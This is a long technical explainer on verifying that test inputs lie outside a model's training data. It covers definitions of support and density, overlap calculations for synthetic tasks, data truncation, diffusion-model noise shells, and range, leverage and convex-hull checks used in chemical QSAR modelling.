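# How to verify that a test input is out-of-distribution relative to the training data

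## What it means for an input to lie outside the training data

Researchers train a machine-learning model on one set of examples, the training data, and evaluate it on another, the test data. Test data are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they differ from the training data in some stated way, and in-distribution (ID) if they resemble the training data. The difference matters because good results on OOD inputs suggest that the model has learnt something general, whereas good results on ID inputs may reflect little more than the inputs' similarity to training examples. A claim that a model generalises out of distribution, or fails to, therefore depends on evidence that the test inputs really lay outside the training data.

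That evidence can be lost without anyone noticing. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 object classes. ImageNet itself is a standard collection made up mostly of photographs, so the sketches were out-of-distribution for the ImageNet-trained models they were meant to test. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on captioned images from the web. It did far better on sketches than the ImageNet models had, and many researchers took this for OOD generalisation.

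In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined LAION-200M, a public set of about 200 million captioned web images that researchers can use to train their own CLIP models. Using a classifier at a strict setting, they found that at least 7.9% of the set, some 16 million images, were renditions (sketches, paintings and other pictures with simplified textures), compared with 0.4% of ImageNet at the same setting. On most rendition tests, CLIP models that they trained only on photographs were about 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on mixed data.

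The images in ImageNet-Sketch have not changed since 2019, and they are still labelled out-of-distribution (OOD) even though the training data has changed. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) lists the dataset as OOD in experiments on CLIP, with ImageNet as the in-distribution reference. OpenAI had been more careful on its CLIP release page, where it wrote that the model generalises poorly to images "not covered in its pre-training dataset". Its example was handwritten digits, on which CLIP reached 88% accuracy, compared with 99.75% for humans.

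### Training set, distribution, support, density, embedding

The training set is a finite list of examples that anyone with access can count, search and read. The training distribution is the random process assumed to have produced that list, such as a program that generates synthetic examples or a web crawl with its filters. It assigns a probability to every region of possible inputs, including regions where the list has no examples.

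A distribution's density at a point is the amount of probability per unit of length, area or volume close to that point. Its support is the smallest closed region that holds all the probability. A point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood around it, however small, has a nonzero probability of containing an example drawn from the distribution.

Suppose each input is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 with probability 0.9, and uniformly from 1 to 2 with probability 0.1. The density is 0.9 on the lower half and 0.1 on the upper half, and the support is the whole interval from 0 to 2. The probability that a training set of ten numbers contains none above 1 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A search of such a training set would correctly find nothing between 1 and 2, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the distribution has no support there. With 1,000 numbers, such a gap would almost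 never occur.

The opposite mistake is to treat the list of training examples as the distribution. The support of a finite list is only the points on it, so every test input that isn't an exact copy of a training example would count as outside, which is true but useless. Statements about support or density are useful only when they describe the process that generated the data, and unless a researcher specified that process, they have to be inferred from the sample.

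The last term, embedding, refers to the vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network produces from an input such as an image or a sentence. Inputs that the network treats as similar tend to have nearby embeddings, which makes it possible to measure distance between inputs when comparing their raw values doesn't work. For example, shifting a photograph a few pixels to the left can change almost every pixel value but barely change the embedding.

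### Five claims that share one label

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warned that because the term is ambiguous, people can believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases. They separated four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Someone checking a test set will find it more useful to divide claims that inputs are OOD by what each claim requires of the inputs, which gives at least five claims.

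The weakest meaning is that the test distribution differs from the training distribution. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term this way, and adds that the label alone does not determine what changed. If the test process in the example above reverses the proportions, so that 90% of test numbers fall between 1 and 2, the average input moves from 0.6 to 1.4. This is a large distribution shift, but every test number still lies between 0 and 2, inside the training support. A training set of 1,000 would have about 100 numbers between 1 and 2, so a test input of 1.5 would usually have a training neighbour within 0.01.

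The test density is at most nine times the training density everywhere. If the correct answers follow the same rule in both distributions, a model's average test error is therefore at most nine times its average error under the training distribution.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, give a hypothetical image example with the same structure. In the training data, 90% of cats appear indoors and 90% of dogs outdoors, and in the test data the pattern reverses. A classifier that relies on the background will do badly, even though its training data included indoor dogs and outdoor cats. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists three reasons why a model with very low error on its training distribution may fail on another: the new inputs lie in a region that the training data did not cover, the labels follow a different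 rule, or the model relied on a shortcut that worked only on the training distribution. Only the first requires an unfamiliar input, and the second can occur when the inputs do not change at all.

A stronger claim is that a particular test point lies outside the support, as 2.5 does in the number example. A point between two clusters of training data can also lie outside it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes training sets with "holes", such as a collection of cats and dogs from which some breeds are missing. Whether a hole in the set is also a hole in the distribution is the same problem as with the ten numbers. Outside the support, the density ratio has zero in its denominator, so the guarantee of nine times the error no longer holds and nothing in the training distribution limits how wrong the model can be.

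Taken strictly, though, the claim that a test input lies outside the support of the training distribution is often false by construction. The standard Gaussian has density e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), which shrinks very fast as x moves away from zero but never reaches zero, so every finite number is inside the support. A researcher who draws training inputs from this distribution and tests at x = 10, ten standard deviations from the centre, is therefore still testing inside the support, even though the density there is about 7.7 × 10⁻²³ and fewer than one draw in 10²² would land that far out.

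The strict claim that an input has zero probability under the training distribution works better for discrete things. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) considers a finite list of tasks in a language model's pretraining and a target task that is not on the list, so the target task's prior probability is exactly zero. For photographs, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a softer definition, calling an input out-of-support if one "could not reasonably" expect the training distribution to produce it.

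The softer version still separates kinds of shifted data on which models perform differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pretrained models with 78 trained only on ImageNet, and measured how far each pretrained model's accuracy on shifted data exceeded what its ordinary accuracy would predict. The largest gain was 1.80% on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs that closely resemble ImageNet, but some models gained substantially on ImageNet-Sketch. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell ImageNet-Sketch from ImageNet, found that many sketches looked as if they could have come from ImageNet, and split the sketches into two groups on that basis.

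When no input is strictly outside the training data, a test point can instead be called out-of-distribution if it lies where training density is low. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) in effect uses this definition, training models on tasks drawn from a known distribution and testing them on tasks increasingly far from its peak. Performance worsens with distance, but more slowly when the training distribution has heavier tails, meaning that density falls off less steeply. This definition requires choosing a cut-off for "low". Density also depends on how the input is represented. For example, numbers spread evenly from 1 to 100 have uniform density, but their logarithms are concentrated towards the upper end.

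In high dimensions, probability density can be a misleading guide to whether an input resembles the training data. Nearly all samples from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions lie in a thin shell about 32 units from the centre. The density at the centre is more than 10²⁰⁰ times the density in the shell, but samples practically never fall near the centre because that region has so little volume. An input at the exact centre would have the highest possible density but resemble nothing in a training set drawn from this distribution.

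A test input can also be considered out-of-distribution when its embedding lies far from the embeddings of the training examples. This definition does not involve densities, and it can disagree with the claims above. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) separates "statistically OOD" from "representationally OOD" test sets and finds that 92% of one supposedly novel set lay inside the region that the training data occupied. The weakness of this definition is that the result depends partly on the network that made the embeddings, since a network that ignores colour will give a red and a green traffic light the same embedding.

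Finally, much of the work on OOD detection uses the term for a test point whose class, domain or combination of the two is absent from training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) hold in *OpenOOD*, a benchmark suite, that for most tasks OOD samples should share no labels with the training data. They call a change of category "semantic shift" and a change of style or setting "covariate shift". Their near-OOD datasets have only semantic shift, while their far-OOD datasets also have covariate shift. Choosing a different dataset does not guarantee that its classes are absent from training, because datasets can overlap. Yang and colleagues had to remove 1,207 images from TinyImageNet before using it as OOD data for models trained on CIFAR-10, because those images belonged to CIFAR-10's ten classes.

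Domains are harder to check because they seldom come with labels. Mayilvahanan and colleagues distinguish sample contamination, where the training data contain copies or near-copies of test images, from domain contamination, where the training data contain other images in the test domain's style. Removing duplicates fixes only sample contamination. A combination of features can also be missing from the training data when each feature is present. For example, a training set may contain cats, dogs, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes but no outdoor cats, and listing its classes and settings separately would not reveal this.

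Papers switch between these meanings, sometimes within a page. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) defines OOD as everything outside the training support, then restricts its study to inputs from new classes. If dogs are a training class, a photo of a dog in light that the training distribution never produces is OOD under the definition but excluded from the study. The restriction is reasonable and explicit, but the results don't support conclusions about OOD inputs in the broader sense.

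### Verifying a test set and detecting odd inputs

The large literature on OOD detection addresses a different situation from the one in this report. A deployed system receives a stream of inputs from unknown sources and must quickly decide, one at a time, which to distrust. Krumpl and colleagues give the standard form, in which a function computes a score for the input, and the system accepts the input if the score reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise. The detector usually works from the model's outputs or internal activations.

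Someone verifying a test set for an experiment has more time and may have more information. The inputs are fixed in advance, the training data may be searchable, and the answer should not depend on the model's response, as detection scores do. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detection methods on 56 models with the same architecture, all trained on ImageNet by different recipes. Success depended strongly on the pairing of recipe and method, even though the test images' relation to ImageNet never changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) goes further, arguing that detectors built on a classifier answer a different question from whether an input is OOD. For example, a network can learn to tell cats from dogs without learning features that would identify an input as neither.

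A model's poor performance on an input does not show that the input lies outside the training data. For models whose training data are closed, *OODBench* (2026) treats a drop in performance as evidence that its images are OOD. But a familiar input can also be hard because it is blurred or cluttered, or because its label is debatable. And if inputs count as OOD because the model performs poorly on them, the claim that the model fails out of distribution is true by definition, so no experiment could test it.

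### Which training data count

Most current models learn in at least two stages: pretraining on a huge general collection, then fine-tuning on a smaller one chosen for a task. An input can therefore lie outside the fine-tuning data but well inside the pretraining data. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from several genres, and counted a test pair as OOD when its genre differed from that of the training pairs. One model, Qwen-2.5-7B, did much better than the others, and the paper suggests that the dataset may have leaked into its pretraining. If so, the held-out genre was already in the model's pretraining data, though absent from its fine-tuning data.

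A theorem of Cohen-Wang and colleagues shows why pretraining has to be considered. It concerns logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fine-tuned on inputs that never vary in certain directions. Each step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the weights by a combination of the fine-tuning inputs, so it cannot change them in those directions. The final weights are therefore the sum of a part determined by the fine-tuning data and the starting weights' component along the missing directions, which is left over from pretraining. This means pretraining influences the classifier only on inputs outside the fine-tuning data. The theorem does not cover large neural networks, which are not linear classifiers, though the experiments on ImageNet suggest the same pattern. However, the largest pretrained model in those experiments was trained on two billion image–text pairs,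 and its gains on sketches may come partly from sketches in that data.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tried to account for pretraining when testing fine-tuned models by dividing test images into "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining". Every fine-tuning method they evaluated performed poorly on the out-of-pretraining images. The split is based on how closely the pretrained model already matched an image's embedding to that of its label, which measures how well the model learnt the pairing rather than whether the image was in the pretraining data. An image could score low even if the pretraining data contained a near-copy with a misleading caption.

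The right reference data depend on the claim. If the claim is that fine-tuning on one genre transfers to another, the natural reference is the fine-tuning data, but pretraining has to be ruled out as another explanation. If the claim is that a model can handle inputs unlike any it was trained on, the reference includes both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by training a model from scratch, which leaves only one training set to check. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model only on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then tested it on stories with typos. A search of the training stories could show whether they do contain misspellings.

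The five claims call for different evidence:

| Claim about the test data | Check that can settle it |
|---|---|
| Their distribution differs from the training distribution | Compare the two formulas if both are available; otherwise run a statistical test on samples from each |
| A point lies outside the training support | Derive the support from the known generating process; a finite sample alone cannot prove it |
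| A point lies where training density is low | Compute the density, or estimate it, and state the coordinates and cut-off |
| A point is far from the training data in a representation | Measure the nearest-neighbour distance, and name the network, metric and cut-off |
| A class, domain or combination is absent from training | Search or classify the training data themselves, at every stage the claim covers |

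## Computing overlap and truncating the data when the training distribution is known

In a synthetic experiment, researchers write the program that generates the training data, so they know the training distribution exactly and can calculate how likely a test input is to fall inside its support. They can also change the program so that it never produces anything near a test input, then retrain the model.

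### The probability that a test input falls inside the support

*Positional Attention* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers on simple list computations, such as sorting numbers or keeping a running total. It compared a standard transformer with one whose attention, the mechanism that decides which entries to combine, depends only on positions in the list, not on the numbers themselves. When the test numbers went beyond the training range, the position-based model's error stayed much more stable. How far this counts as OOD generalisation depends on how many test lists fell outside the training support.

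For each training list, a program draws two bounds uniformly from −2 to 2, then draws the list's n elements uniformly between them. Any list with all its elements between −2 and 2 can arise, so the training support is the set of all such lists. For test lists, the program draws the bounds from −2c to 2c, where c is a scale factor above 1, and redraws them if both fall between −2 and 2. Some test lists will still be inside the support. For example, bounds of −1 and 2.5 could produce the list (0.3, 1.7), which could also have been a training list.

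The appendix to *Positional Attention* derives an upper limit on how often this happens. Halving every number leaves the problem unchanged and makes the training range −1 to 1 and the test range −c to c. The derivation then has four steps:

1. Each bound falls inside the training range with probability 1/c. After the program has rejected the pairs with both bounds inside, exactly one is inside with probability 2/(c+1), and neither is inside with probability (c−1)/(c+1).
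2. Suppose the lower bound s is inside and the upper bound t is not. Each element falls below 1 with probability (1−s)/(t−s), so all n do with that probability raised to the power n. Averaging over t and s gives a probability P₁ of at most [3(1 − 1/cⁿ⁻¹) + 1] / [4(n−1)(c−1)]. By symmetry, the same holds if only the upper bound is inside.
3. Suppose neither bound is inside. Half the time both are on the same side of the training range, and no element can fall inside it. Otherwise they straddle the range, and all n elements land inside with probability (2/(t−s))ⁿ. For n of 3 or more, the average of this is P₂ = 4[1 − 2(2/(c+1))ⁿ⁻² + 1/cⁿ⁻²] / [(c−1)²(n−1)(n−2)].
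4. The overlap is the weighted sum 2/(c+1) × P₁ + (c−1)/(c+1) × ½ × P₂.

For lists of eight numbers and a scale factor of 10, P₁ is at most 0.0159 and P₂ is 0.0012. The overlap is then at most 2/11 × 0.0159 + 9/11 × ½ × 0.0012, or about 0.0034.

For lists of two numbers and a scale factor of 2, Back de Luca and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.4375 on the overlap. This limit holds, but the printed derivation contains an error. When n is 2, the average in step 3 is P₂ = 4 ln((c+1)²/4c)/(c−1)², and the appendix omits the factor of 4. Restoring it raises the limit to 0.495. Solving the integral in step 2 exactly gives P₁ = 0.451 instead of the limit of 0.625, so the true overlap is 2/3 × 0.451 + 1/3 × ½ × 0.471 = 0.379. At a scale factor of 3, the error makes the result wrong, because the printed formula gives an upper limit of 0.195 when the true overlap is 0.225.

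Simulation can easily catch an error of this kind. A million simulated test lists would estimate an overlap of 0.379 with a standard error of about 0.0005. Simulation also tests the code that generated the data, which may not match the formula in the paper.

| List length | Scale factor | Probability that a test list is inside the training support | Expected number in 1,000 test lists |
|---|---|---|---|
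| 2 | 2 | 37.9% | 379 |
| 2 | 3 | 22.5% | 225 |
| 32 | 3 | 0.83% | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.34% | 3 |

The program draws new bounds for every list, which makes the overlap larger than if it drew each element independently from the whole test range. With independent draws, eight numbers at a scale factor of 10 would all land inside the training range with probability 10⁻⁸. With new bounds for each list, the upper bound sometimes falls just above the training range, and then most or all of the elements land inside it. The overlap therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/n as the list length n grows, and to 1/c² as the scale factor c grows.

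The middle rows of the table correspond to an experiment in which Back de Luca and colleagues trained models on lists of 2 to 32 numbers and tested them on numbers from −6 to 6. The standard transformer got rapidly worse as lists grew longer. Nearly a quarter of the two-number test lists were inside the training support, compared with fewer than 1% of the 32-number lists. This difference in overlap probably explains little of the trend. Even if the model made no errors on lists inside the support and equally large errors on all the others, the difference would raise the average error by only 28%.

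### From a probability to a statement about 1,000 test lists

These probabilities describe the recipe, so any particular test set will contain somewhat more or fewer overlapping lists than expected. Back de Luca and colleagues use the additive Chernoff bound, which limits how likely the share of overlapping lists is to exceed its expected value by a given amount. If each of N independent test lists falls inside the support with probability at most p, the share inside it is p + ε or more with probability at most e^(−2Nε²).

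For two-number lists at a scale factor of 2, they take p = 0.4375 and ε = 0.0625, which sum to 0.5. With N = 1,000, the bound is e^(−7.8), or about 0.0004, so with probability above 0.9995, at least half the test lists are outside the training support. For eight-number lists at a scale factor of 10, they take p = 0.0034 and ε = 0.0466, which sum to 0.05. They conclude that, with probability above 0.98, more than 95% of these lists are outside the training support.

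The second conclusion could be stronger, because the additive bound does not tighten when p is small. If about three lists in 1,000 are expected to overlap, the binomial distribution gives a probability above 99.9% that at most ten are inside and therefore that at least 99% are outside.

Someone who has the test lists can check each one for an element below −2 or above 2, delete the lists without one, and report results on the rest, all without calculating a probability. The calculation is useful for designing an experiment, or for judging a published one that describes how the data was generated but doesn't include the data.

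With discrete inputs, the overlap may not need to be calculated. In another of their tasks, Back de Luca and colleagues trained models to follow patterns in sequences of the letters a to e and tested them on sequences of f to j, so the overlap was zero by construction. Both kinds of transformer did poorly. This result is hard to interpret because training presumably never adjusted the embeddings of the new letters, and the models may have failed for that reason alone.

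### Truncating the training data around a test point

When the training distribution is Gaussian, calculating the overlap doesn't help, because a Gaussian has nonzero density everywhere. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) changed the training distribution to address this problem in *Swing-By Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*.

Their structured identity mapping task requires a network to output its input unchanged. The training inputs come from Gaussian clusters, each centred on a different axis, and the test input is the point that combines the coordinates of all the centres. With centres at (1, 0) and (0, 2), for example, the test point is (1, 2). The task is a simplified model of combining concepts, where one axis might stand for colour and the other for size.

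The researchers recorded the network's output at the test point throughout training. In networks with several layers, the output first moved towards the right answer, then turned towards one of the training clusters, and finally came back. The test error fell, rose and fell again. Yang, Park and colleagues call this swing-by dynamics and argue that it is an OOD phenomenon, which should largely disappear if a training cluster reaches close to the test point. They therefore had to show that no cluster did. Their procedure was as follows:

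1. Plot all the training points together with the test point and the path of the network's output, and look for training points near the test point.
2. Find the cluster centre closest to the origin, and take half its distance from the origin as a radius.
3. Draw training points from the original distribution, discard any that fall within this radius of the test point, and keep drawing until the training set reaches its full size.
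4. Train a network on the truncated data with the same settings.
5. Compare its output path with that of the network trained on the original data.

The plot showed no training points close to the test point. Truncation discarded only a few points, and the output path barely changed.

Truncation puts the test point outside the training support, since the new distribution gives zero probability to everything within the radius. It also keeps the training set at its original size, so a change in the result cannot come from having less data. Pruning removes items from an existing collection, so it shrinks the training set unless the researchers can find replacements.

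If the result stays the same, it did not depend on rare training points near the test point. How much this tells us depends on how many such points there were. In the example, the centre at (0, 2) is 1 unit from the test point and the centre at (1, 0) is 2 units from it. The smaller of the centres' distances from the origin is 1, so the radius is 0.5. A point from the nearer cluster is therefore discarded only if it lies at least 0.5 from its cluster's centre in the direction of the test point.

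In the experiment that Yang, Park and colleagues repeated with truncation, the clusters had a standard deviation of 0.05, so a training point would have to fall ten standard deviations from its cluster's center to be removed. The probability of that is about 10⁻²³, and each cluster had only 5,000 points. Truncation therefore removed practically nothing. The two networks trained on effectively the same distribution, so the comparison could hardly have come out differently. It confirms that the test point was far from the training data, but the distance of ten standard deviations had already shown that.

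With a standard deviation of 0.2, the edge of the excluded circle would be only 2.5 standard deviations from the cluster's centre. A straight line at that distance cuts off 0.62% of the cluster, and the circle contains less, about 0.4%, or roughly 20 of the 5,000 points. Retraining without those points would test whether they mattered.

Researchers can also make the test more demanding by increasing the radius. With the original standard deviation of 0.05 and a radius of 0.9, truncation would remove about 2% of the nearer cluster. Removing that much starts to change the cluster's average position and spread, which could itself affect training. Researchers can control for this by training another network on data with a matching circle removed from the far side of the cluster. If removing points near the test point changes the result and removing their mirror images does not, nearness to the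 test point is the likely cause.

Truncating the data is more informative for nonlinear networks than for linear ones like those in the truncation experiment, whose output is a matrix multiplied by their input. Yang, Park and colleagues show that the training error of a linear network depends on the data only through the averages of the squares and products of the coordinates. A few training points near the test point can therefore affect the network only by shifting these averages. A nonlinear network can also memorise those points and use them just for similar inputs.

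### Measuring when a diffusion model leaves its training region

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. In training, it learns to recover a clean image x from a noisy version z = αx + σε, where ε is Gaussian noise. Because the noise is Gaussian, the support of these noisy inputs is again the whole space, but in d dimensions the length of ε is nearly always close to √d, so nearly all noisy versions of a given training image lie in a thin shell around αx with a radius of about σ√d.

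*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result to bound the thickness of the shell. For any positive k, the length of the noise lies between √(d − 2√(kd)) and √(d + 2√(kd) + 2k) with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−k). The paper sets k to 5, which makes the probability at least 98.65%. If each image is represented by 4,096 numbers (d = 4,096), the noise length then lies between 61.7 and 66.3, within about 4% of √4,096 = 64.

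*Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses this geometry to test points that the model reaches while generating an image. For each such point z, the test measures the distance from z to αx for every training image x, divides each distance by σ√d, and keeps the ratio closest to 1. A ratio near 1 means that z is in the shell of some training image, and a ratio well above 1 means that it is outside all of them.

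They applied the test to a model trained on ImageNet, using 100 samples at each of 100 noise levels. The ratio stayed close to 1 for noisy training images. For images the model was generating, the ratio rose above 1 within the first few steps, and the images stayed outside the shells for the rest of the process.

The shell width from Dodson and colleagues suits this test better than the one from Song and colleagues. Song and colleagues' printed formula for a region containing 95% of the noisy inputs allows distances up to 1.73 radii either side of the shell. This includes everything from the centre out to 2.7 radii, so it would count many points as inside that are far from any shell.

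An input can also lie outside the shells and still belong to the distribution of natural images. Suppose a new photograph is a distance D from the nearest training image. In high dimensions the noise is almost perpendicular to the difference between the two images, so by Pythagoras the ratio for a noisy version of the photograph is about √(1 + α²D²/(σ²d)). As the noise level σ falls, the ratio grows without limit unless the photograph is an exact copy of a training image.

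The model that Song and colleagues tested uses σ = t and α = 1 − t, where t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (a clean image). If D is half of √d, the ratio is 1.12 at t = 0.5 and 4.6 at t = 0.1. With 4,096 dimensions, even an ordinary photograph leaves the shell once t drops below about 0.65.

Dodson and colleagues confirmed this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Using 1,000 training images and 1,000 held-out images, they estimated how often noisy versions of the held-out images fell inside a training image's shell. This happened usually at high noise levels and rarely at low ones, even though both sets came from the same distribution. The right baseline for a generated image's path through the shells is therefore the path of held-out images at the same noise levels. Only a ratio clearly above theirs suggests that the generated image's path is unusual.

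Another option is to measure distance from the data as a whole instead of from individual training images. *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Guidance via Curvature-Adaptive Tubular Correction* (2026) does this by assuming that clean images fill an n-dimensional surface that is locally flat. Noisy images then concentrate at a distance of about σ√(d−n) from a scaled copy of the surface, whether or not their clean versions were in the training set. The paper uses this idea to limit corrections that would push an image into regions poorly covered in training. However, nobody knows the exact surface for real images, whereas distances to the training images can be measured directly.

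Song and colleagues also tested whether the limited training region affects what the model generates. They computed the function that the network had to learn from 100,000 ImageNet images and kept it fixed. They varied only the region where the network was trained, by adding noisy versions of other ImageNet images to the inputs. As the training region grew, the model increasingly reproduced the 100,000 images instead of generating new ones. So the gaps between the shells seem to matter, since the model's ability to generate new images depended on not training it there.

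### Small steps outside the support and new combinations

An input can be outside the support and still be easy for a model. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained diffusion models to draw circles of a requested size, using only the 16 whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. A radius of 12.5 pixels had zero probability in training, so it is as much outside the support as a radius of 30. Yet the models drew 96.8% of sizes between the training values correctly, compared with 51.5% of sizes outside the range. Many researchers would call a radius of 12.5 in-distribution, which is consistent if they define the training region as the interval from 5 to 20 instead of the 16 values.

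The average of 51.5% also doesn't show how steeply performance fell as the radius grew. Every model succeeded up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed from 27 upwards. If Sethi and colleagues had tested only radii of 21 to 24, all of which are outside both the list and the interval, the models would have appeared to extrapolate well. Similarly, a single element of 2.01 is enough to put a number list outside the support. Anyone who reports that test inputs lie outside the support should therefore also report how far outside they are.

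That distance depends on how you measure the inputs. In another experiment, Sethi and colleagues trained models to draw arrows at angles from 45° to 315° and tested them on the rest of the circle. Because angles wrap around, no test angle was more than 45° from the training range, even though 0 and 315 are far apart as numbers. Four of ten models handled all the test angles well, and three failed near 0°, the angle furthest from the training data.

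An input can also be outside the support when each of its values is familiar. In the structured identity mapping task, the test point (1, 2) takes its first coordinate from one cluster and its second from the other. Yang, Park and colleagues built an image version, in which a diffusion model trained on big red, big blue and small red circles had to draw a small blue one. The model eventually succeeded, which shows that it could combine a familiar size with a familiar colour, but not that it could produce a new size or colour. Truncating the data around the small blue circle would not change this, because the small red and big blue circles would remain. To test a new colour, the researchers would have to remove every blue circle.

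The number lists instead had new values in a familiar arrangement. A model might pass one kind of test and fail the other, so calling the inputs "outside the support" doesn't fully describe what the model has generalised to.

New combinations of factors need a separate check. Sethi and colleagues varied the share of combinations that appeared in training and the number of examples of each. Models trained on many combinations with few examples of each did better on unseen combinations than models trained on few combinations with many examples of each. The number of distinct combinations in a training set is therefore a better guide than its size to how well it prepares a model for new ones. Their four shapes and eight colours give only 32 combinations, so a researcher can list those present in training and compare the test set against the list. Continuous factors such as size and position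 can't be listed this way, so the researcher must define the region that the training data span, for example by its convex hull.

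## Ranges, leverage and convex hulls

For most real data, nobody has a formula for the training distribution. If the inputs have meaningful numeric features, such as a patient's age or a molecule's weight, a researcher can instead check whether a test input lies in the region that the training examples occupy. The simplest method is to check separately whether each feature falls within its training range. Leverage also accounts for how the features vary together, and the convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the training examples.

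### The range of each feature

A range check records the smallest and largest training value of each feature, and flags a test input if any of its values falls outside its feature's range. A flag is easy to verify. For example, if the oldest patient in the training data was 80, a 95-year-old patient is outside the training range for age.

Passing the range check is much weaker evidence than failing it. Chemists use the term "bounding box" for the region where every feature is within its training range. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (2012) points out that the box ignores correlations between features and cannot reveal empty regions inside it. Suppose two features each run from 1 to 7, and the training data are the 19 pairs of whole numbers that differ by at most 1, such as (3, 3) and (7, 6). The pair (6, 2) is well within both ranges,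 but no training example combines a high first value with a low second one. The closest training examples, (4, 3) and (5, 4), are 2.24 units away, whereas every training example has another 1 unit away.

One bad record can also disable the check. If someone enters a patient's age as 800, every real age above the minimum will pass.

A range check flags more ordinary inputs as the number of features grows. A new value from the same distribution as n training values is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it falls outside their range with probability 2/(n+1). With 1,000 training examples, that probability is 0.2% for one feature, but with 1,000 independent features, about 86% of ordinary inputs would fall outside at least one range.

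### Leverage

Leverage comes from linear regression, where it measures how strongly an example can pull the fitted line towards itself. Let X be a matrix with one row per training example, each row consisting of a 1 followed by the example's p features, and let x be the test input written the same way. Its leverage is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

Leverage grows as the input moves away from the centre of the training data, and faster in directions where the training examples vary little. The usual warning value in chemical modelling is 3(p+1)/n, where n is the number of training examples. Some papers, such as *Quantitative structure–activity relationship to predict the anti-malarial activity*, count the column of ones in p and so write the same value as 3p/n. The leverages of the training examples always average (p+1)/n, so the warning value is three times the average.

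For the 19 pairs above, subtracting the mean of 4 from each feature leaves the leverage unchanged and simplifies the arithmetic. Each feature's squares then sum to 66 and the products of the two features sum to 60. If u and v are the test input's centred values, the formula becomes

h = 1/19 + (66u² − 120uv + 66v²)/756,

where 756 is 66² − 60². For the pair (6, 2), u is 2 and v is −2, so h = 0.05 + 1.33 = 1.39. The warning value is 3 × 3/19 = 0.47, so leverage flags the point that the range check missed. The pair (6, 6) is just as far from the centre in ordinary distance, but its leverage is only 0.12 because it lies in the direction in which the training data vary.

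The warning value is a rule of thumb, and its strictness depends on the number of features. With Gaussian features and a large training set, it flags about 1.8% of new in-distribution inputs when there are two features and about 0.04% when there are ten. Leverage needs at least p+1 training examples, since otherwise XᵀX has no inverse. It measures distance from a single centre, so it suits data that form one roughly elliptical cloud.

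### The applicability domain in chemical regulation

Regulators ask chemists for these checks. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from numerical descriptors of its structure. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list five pieces of information that should accompany such a model, the third of which is "a defined domain of applicability". According to the explanatory note, QSARs are reductionist models, which can give reliable predictions only for certain types of structure, physicochemical property and mechanism of action.

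Once the domain is defined, each input still has to be checked against it. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) warns that even a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions, and has assessors check whether each substance falls within the model's domain.

The principles did not specify a method, and practice is still uneven. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* (2025), which covers models of thyroid disruption, found no universally accepted method. Of the models it covered, 32 (about 37%) did not explicitly define a domain. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS* (2026), on a family of fluorinated chemicals, combined the bounding box with leverage.

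An applicability domain is meant to be a region where predictions are reliable, which requires more than coverage by the training data. Two molecules can have similar descriptors but act on the body by different mechanisms, so the model could be wrong about a substance that passes both geometric checks.

### Testing whether a point is in the convex hull

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The convex hull of the training data is the smallest convex set that contains every training example. With one feature, the hull is the range, and with two, it is the polygon formed by a rubber band stretched around the points.

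Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training examples. A test point x is therefore inside if and only if there are weights w₁, …, wₙ such that:

- every weight is zero or more,
- the weights sum to 1, and
- w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = x, where x₁, …, xₙ are the training examples.

Checking whether a test input lies in the convex hull of the training data is a linear feasibility problem, which standard linear-programming software can solve. There is no objective to minimise; the software only has to determine whether some weighted average of the training examples, with non-negative weights, equals the test input. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, used this formulation to avoid constructing the hull, which can have on the order of n^(k/2) faces for n examples and k features, or about 10¹⁵ for 1,000 examples and ten features. Their test took seconds even with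 very large numbers of variables.

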